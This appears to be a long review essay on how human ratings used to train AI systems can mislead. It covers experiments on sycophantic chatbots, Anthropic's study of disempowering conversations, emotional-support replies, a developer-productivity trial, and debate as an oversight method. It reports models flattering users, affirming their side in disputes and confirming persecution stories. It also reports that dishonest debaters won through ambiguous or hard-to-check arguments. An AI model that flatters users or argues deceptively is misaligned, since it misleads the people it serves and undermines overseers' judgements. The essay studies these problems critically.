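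In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read one reply, which either affirmed what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the model affirmed them:

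| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated affirming advice higher than critical advice and trusted its source more, though it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

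In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from AI. People rated the reply higher when told it came from a human, but its affirmation influenced them about as much either way. Knowing that a reply comes from AI may lead users to rate it lower without protecting them from its influence.

Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes, with no neutral condition. They found that people often took a neutral reply as agreement. Without a neutral condition, the results can't show how much of the gap came from affirmation making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Each participant also received only one kind of reply, so "preferred" here means that one group gave higher ratings than the other.

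Whether it is a harm for people to become less willing to apologise depends on who was at fault. For the imagined disputes, the researchers judged fault by the forum's verdict, and they got similar results on the models' behaviour when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. For the real conflicts, they had no verdict. The critical model told people they had behaved unacceptably whatever they had done, so some of those it persuaded to make amends may have had nothing to apologise for. The ratings in the third experiment show that people like being told they are right, but they do not show that people like bad advice.

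The study's experiments show that affirming replies change people's intentions, but they don't show what leads models to give such replies. In the imagined disputes, the affirming replies were based on GPT-4o's own verdicts, and in the live chats the model was following the researchers' instructions. None of the experiments compared a model trained on users' ratings with one trained without them. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study later published in *Science*, therefore overstates the findings when it says they establish a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave.

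### Thumbs ratings of real conversations

Experiments like these use short conversations that researchers arranged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that people started themselves. The lead authors work at Anthropic and had access to 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. A language model classified the conversations so that no person had to read them.

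The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values. In some conversations Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others it wrote complete romantic messages, over dozens of exchanges, for users who appeared to send them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, concerning false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

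The team also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true within every subject area, so it wasn't simply because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

The ratings looked different where the transcript contained signs that harm had actually followed:

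| Signs in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
|---|---|
| User had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User had acted on a moral judgement that was not their own | Much lower |
| User had taken an action that went against their values | Much lower |

Users in the last two groups had often expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had drafted. Their low ratings partly reflect the definition, since regret was one of the signs the classifier used. Still, the pattern resembles the shopping experiment, in which satisfaction fell once customers learned what they had bought. People who had come to believe something false usually had not found out that it was false, and they remained satisfied.

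A rating after a conversation can't show what the user would have thought of a different reply. Someone who has talked to Claude for an hour about a failing marriage may give a thumbs-up out of gratitude for the company, even if the advice was poor. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ratings of alternative answers and that each rating applies to a whole conversation.

They therefore also tested a preference model (or reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to get them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers they were selected from. So training on this model would be less likely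 to encourage the behaviour than training on raw thumbs ratings, but would do little to discourage it.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. The people who give ratings may have changed too. If 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about failed tasks and 20 cases of disempowerment potential, the share is 2%. If a better model then cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 20 cases make up 3.3%. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot.

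The standard in this study is meant to be the user's own, because a person is disempowered only if their beliefs are false or their judgements and actions don't fit their values. But a language model had to guess those values from a single transcript. A person can ask someone else what to do and still be independent, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A user who has thought about it and wants the chatbot to write their messages could reasonably object to the classification.

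### Emotional support

Clinical training offers another standard for judging conversations with distressed users. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguished three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the person, offer another way of seeing the situation, or endorse the person's account of what happened and who was to blame. A reply that offers another view can be as gentle as one that endorses the person's account.

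The researchers had a version of GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing. But as a friend, the model endorsed the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than it did as a therapist, and offered fewer alternative views.

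Ninety-four adults without clinical training then rated a sample of 90 replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Replies in the role of a friend averaged 2.87, those in the role of a therapist 2.78 and those without a role 2.73, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The same adults also marked whether each reply contained particular behaviours, as two raters from a university's counselling programme had done for 60 of the replies. In 60% of the cases where both counselling raters had found a form of endorsement, a majority of the untrained raters noticed it too.

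Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluations have a blind spot, but the evidence is weaker than their headline figure of 60% suggests. That figure comes from 18 of 30 cases, and untrained raters were only slightly better at noticing when a reply offered another point of view (67%). The two trained raters also often disagreed about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 (plausible range 0.04 to 0.64). The researchers used only cases where both had found endorsement, which presumably excluded the most doubtful ones.

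The trained raters recorded what each reply did, not which replies were better for the person. The idea that endorsement could worsen distress comes from psychological theory and research on friends who dwell on problems together. A person whose employer really has cheated them may need to hear that their anger is justified. Chi and colleagues recognise this, and they did not measure anyone's later wellbeing.

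The helpfulness ratings also came from outsiders, not from the people in distress who wrote the posts. The posters might have preferred the friend much more strongly, because the friend endorsed their own account. Outsiders rated the roles equally helpful, so a developer who asked them which role was more helpful would have learned little about how the roles differed. The researchers would have to compare helpfulness ratings for replies with more and less endorsement, regardless of role, to find out whether outsiders reward endorsement itself.

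### Time saved and time lost

Software work allows a more definite comparison, because people's estimates of how long a job took can be checked against the actual time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real jobs on large software projects they knew well. Random assignment determined whether they could use AI tools for each job.

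Jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The developers themselves reported how long each job took, so the same people supplied both the accurate figures and the mistaken belief. This can happen because a developer does each job only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment supplies the missing comparison. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they rate an answer but can't see what they would have done without it.

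Most developers would accept time as a standard, since they were asked about speed, but they might also want other things. Someone could sensibly prefer 119 minutes of supervising an AI tool to 100 minutes of harder concentration, and then a high rating for the tool would not be a mistake. Becker and colleagues also stress that their result concerns experienced people working on familiar, demanding projects with the tools of early 2025.

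Those tools are now old, and METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. It began a larger experiment in August 2025 and estimated that AI now cut the time by 18% for the original developers who took part again and by 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate ruled out a small slowdown. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR thinks their absence made the savings look smaller than they are.

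For example, if half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and refuse to join, while the other half save nothing and take part, the experiment will find no saving when the true average is 20%. But the developers who refuse do so because they believe AI helps them, and the first trial found that kind of belief to be wrong, so their refusal can't show how much time they save.

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. The tools have improved enough that real gains are likely, but the survey did not record working times to compare with the answers.

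## Why these judgements have been studied so little

Developers could gather some of the missing evidence about raters with existing technology. They could show raters the same pair of answers twice, or train one model with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another without them. Researchers have been asking for work on the human side of training since 2019.

### The call for social scientists

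In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, pointed out that training an AI system on people's answers can fail even if the learning method works perfectly, because people may give poor answers. Most AI safety researchers specialised in machine learning, which Irving and Askell thought was not enough preparation for running careful experiments on people.

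"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) used debate as its main example, a training method Irving had helped propose the year before. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help a good enough judge reach better answers than they could alone, but would reinforce a weaker judge's biases. They called this an intuition, and said only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges.

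"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposes studying debate with people in every role, because language models could not yet hold a debate. The paper describes two informal trials. In the first, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and one of them lied. A layperson who watched believed the liar, having misunderstood the question in a way the honest expert never noticed. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest expert. Two informal trials can't show that the judge's questions made the difference, but the first does show a kind of failure that researchers would miss if they tested only the software.

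Irving and Askell also announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Some work followed, including human studies in 2020. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, these studies found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws.

### The complaint in 2026

Researchers are still making much the same complaint seven years later. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop for cognitive scientists, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list well-known distortions in judgement: irrelevant options shift people's choices, an arbitrary number pulls their estimates towards it, and they stop searching once they find something acceptable. They say these distortions contaminate the feedback used to train AI systems, but that researchers have rarely applied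 this knowledge to judgements of open-ended text. Ghafouri and colleagues go further and say the field has made "almost no effort" to ask whether raters' responses are preferences at all.

These claims are too strong if taken literally, because the experiments on tone, length, source labels and question format all measured how people judge open-ended text. Voudouris and colleagues were arguing for a half-day workshop, not surveying the literature, and two of the five organisers work at AISI, which funds such research.

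AISI's list of open questions allows a better test because it is specific. It concerns raters who judge a model that knows more than they do, and several studies already bear on it:

| AISI's question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Should confident judgements count for more? | After debates, 75% of confident judgements were right, compared with 61% of all judgements (Carro and colleagues) |
| Does discussion before rating help? | It added nothing to a weighted vote (Carro and colleagues) |
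| Does more time help? | People who researched for 20 minutes did no better than copying the model (Recchia and colleagues) |
| Does questioning the model help? | People beat the model in one experiment (Bowman and colleagues) but not in another (Recchia and colleagues) |
| Do raters ignore AI help or follow it too closely? | Possibly both, depending on how the assistant presents it (Google DeepMind) |

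None of these studies trained a model on the judgements, though, and AISI wants to know whether each change would improve the trained model. Making raters more accurate doesn't guarantee that, because they may produce fewer ratings. If quick ratings are right 70% of the time and raters make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. A single slow rating that takes as long as all three is then worth collecting only if it is right more than 78% of the time, or more than 70% if the quick raters all make the same mistakes.

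AISI's list covers raters' mistakes but leaves out their differences in taste or values, because it assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory establish.

### Datasets built for training

Ghafouri and colleagues set out what a dataset needs before anyone can check its ratings. Researchers need repeated items, the same content in different words to detect framing effects, and a randomised order to detect order effects. They also need to know who gave each rating, and to have several questions about the same quality, to find out whether groups read a question differently.

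Most preference datasets lack rater identities, repeated judgements or both, probably because their makers wanted to train reward models. For that purpose, a new pair of answers is usually more useful than a second judgement of an old pair. PRISM and Community Alignment do identify their raters, but deliberate repeats are still rare. The repeats in PRISM apparently arose by chance, when people typed the same greeting in more than one conversation.

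Cost is only a small part of why these judgements have been studied so little. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that running every check on every rating would be expensive, but the small set of repeats they suggest would add only 5% to the cost.

Experiments on difficult questions cost more. Freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours on online research in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $25,000, a lot for a university group. But it is only about 1% of what Mercor's contractors reportedly earn together in a day, so cost can't be the main reason companies have published so little.

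### What companies keep private

Companies already hold much of the data that outsiders lack, including who rated what, when, and under which instructions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. Twelve of these concern how a company acquires its training data, and three of those 12 cover data that people create for the company: the main sources of that data, the instructions workers receive, and workers' pay, location and protections.

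| Company | Data-acquisition items disclosed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 |

OpenAI can therefore have met at most one of the three items on human-created data, although its researchers had described InstructGPT's raters in detail in 2022. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has published its rating guidelines, because the items cover all human-created data, including example answers, and for the previous edition several companies simply stated that they used no human labour. None of the index's 100 items covers how often a company's raters agree with one another.

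Companies have become less willing to submit transparency reports. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the items and made others stricter.

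Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Copyright is a weak reason to withhold instructions to raters, however, because the company or its contractors usually write them. Competition seems a more likely reason, since rivals could learn from the instructions how a company wants its model to behave. IBM's full marks show that disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than people who use a chatbot at home.

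Outsiders can't study these ratings because companies keep them secret, but the companies may have studied them and decided not to publish the results. For example, a laboratory may know exactly how its raters' choices drift during a long shift. The subject may therefore be less neglected than it looks.

### Rewards for better algorithms

Ghafouri and colleagues think the field has its priorities backwards because researchers improve the algorithms that process ratings while neglecting the ratings themselves. The pattern may be older than RLHF. Irving and Askell quote the writer Brian Christian on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by talking to both. Christian observed that almost all the practical writing on the test was about how to make good bots, and very little was about how to be a good judge.

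Benchmarks may encourage this neglect. Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts raters' recorded choices. If raters guessed on 20% of the pairs in a test and reliably picked the better answer on the rest, no reward model could be expected to score above 90%. A team has a clear result to publish if its new algorithm raises the score from 72% to 74%. Collecting more careful ratings changes the test, so nobody can compare the new scores with earlier ones. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't support it with a count of papers or a comparison of budgets.

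Irving and Askell describe another obstacle. To measure how well people judge, researchers need questions with known answers, but developers most need human judgement on questions without known answers, because they could train the model directly on the answers if they had them. Studies therefore tend to use exam questions and programs with tests, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to advice or policy analysis.

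### Disagreement removed as noise

Developers may also remove the evidence of a problem before anyone can study it. Ghafouri and colleagues say that standard practice is to train reward models on the majority's choice and to drop pairs on which raters disagree, or give them less weight.

A developer might have five raters judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers. In 600 pairs, one answer is clearly better and each rater has a 95% chance of choosing it. In the other 400, people are evenly divided. If the developer drops every pair with a three-to-two split, about 586 of the clear pairs remain, but only about 150 of the contested ones.

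| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | 40% | 20% |
| Agreement between two raters | 74% | 87% |

The filtered data look much more reliable, even though no rater has changed their mind. The contested pairs that remain are also misleading, because they reached a majority of at least four to one by chance. Anyone who sees only the filtered data will think people have a clear preference on those pairs.

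Filtering can still make sense, because some disagreement comes from people who aren't trying. Irving and Askell were willing to exclude people who gave poor data, as long as this didn't introduce too much bias. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping the original ratings alongside the filtered set.

### Knowledge that already exists elsewhere

Voudouris and colleagues say that cognitive scientists have studied these questions for decades but have had little influence on how companies build AI systems. This suggests that much of the knowledge exists but has not reached the people who need it. Examples include exam boards' models of harsh and lenient markers, survey research on non-attitudes, and the many experiments on human–AI teams. Irving and Askell also credited earlier projects, including one at the research organisation Ought in which teams of people split hard questions into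 easier ones.

Researchers can use some of these methods almost unchanged to study how people judge AI outputs. For example, a repeated item works the same way in a comparison of two chatbot answers as in a survey about taxes. But some findings may not hold when a model has learned to please the people judging it.

Confidence weighting is an example. AISI notes that pooled estimates are more precise when confident people's judgements get more weight, and cites 2010 work by Bahrami and colleagues on combining judgements. The standard method for pooling independent judgements weights each vote by the log-odds of the person's confidence. Suppose two raters are each 60% sure that an answer is wrong, and a third is 95% sure that it is right. The first two votes have a combined weight of 2 × ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.81, and the third has a weight of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, so the group accepts the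 answer.

Giving the most weight to the most confident rater is the best decision if that rater is confident because they know the subject. But if the answer's fluent explanation made them confident, the weighting gives the most influence to the person it misled. In most older experiments, nobody had optimised the material to win the participants' approval. Researchers need to test confidence weighting on outputs from models trained on human approval to find out whether it still works under that kind of optimisation.

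### Whether human ratings still matter

Some researchers may expect the problem to matter less as developers rely more on verifiable rewards and on training data generated by other models, and less on human preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open possibility, but reply that preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, and that human judgements still shape what counts as helpful or safe. They extend their criticism to LLM judges, which they say also depend on the assumption that a human rating measures something stable.

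The objection is convincing where a program can check the answer. If a unit test decides whether code works, it doesn't matter whether the code's comments would have misled raters. The objection is less convincing for LLM judges and rubrics that developers check against human ratings, because high agreement with those ratings won't reveal an error that the raters share.

Using an LLM judge also makes each human rating matter more. Suppose a company uses 2,000 human ratings to approve a judge that then scores 10 million outputs. Each human rating now supports 5,000 automatic ones. But the fewer human ratings a developer uses, the cheaper they are to check properly. Collecting all 2,000 a second time, at 50 cents each, would cost only $1,000.

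The reply shows that human judgements still enter the process, but not how much an error in them changes the final model. A developer can also give an AI judge written principles to apply instead of fitting it to ratings. Its judgements then depend less on how consistent raters are and more on the views of whoever wrote the principles.

Irving and Askell expected their proposed research to outlast any particular training method because "the algorithms may change; humans will not." Voudouris and colleagues are less sure that humans will stay the same. One of their four questions is how talking to AI systems changes people's values, and they note that new technology has changed values many times before. If they are right, researchers will have to repeat some measurements of raters as people get used to chatbots.

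### Funding since 2025

The largest recent source of money for this work is probably the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million that AISI launched in 2025 with backing from governments, companies and philanthropic donors. The fund invites applications in cognitive science, among other areas. Its total covers many kinds of AI safety research, so it doesn't show how much has gone to studies of human judgement. AISI's agenda contains questions and earlier research, but no findings from funded projects. The partial answers in the table above come from studies that were not part of a single programme.

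The agenda does identify experiments that are ready to run. After finding that debaters could win through ambiguity, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020. It lets a debater question a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate, so the opponent can't quietly change what a vague statement meant. AISI notes that more recent experiments with people, such as those by Michael and colleagues in 2023, did not use cross-examination. It also lists a newer form of debate that nobody had tested in practice, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in 2025 to deal with arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

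Cross-examination is difficult when people play the debaters, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind. In 2019 Irving and Askell had no alternative to human debaters. Language models can now debate, and a researcher can save a copy of a model at any point and question it later, so only the judges still need to be people.
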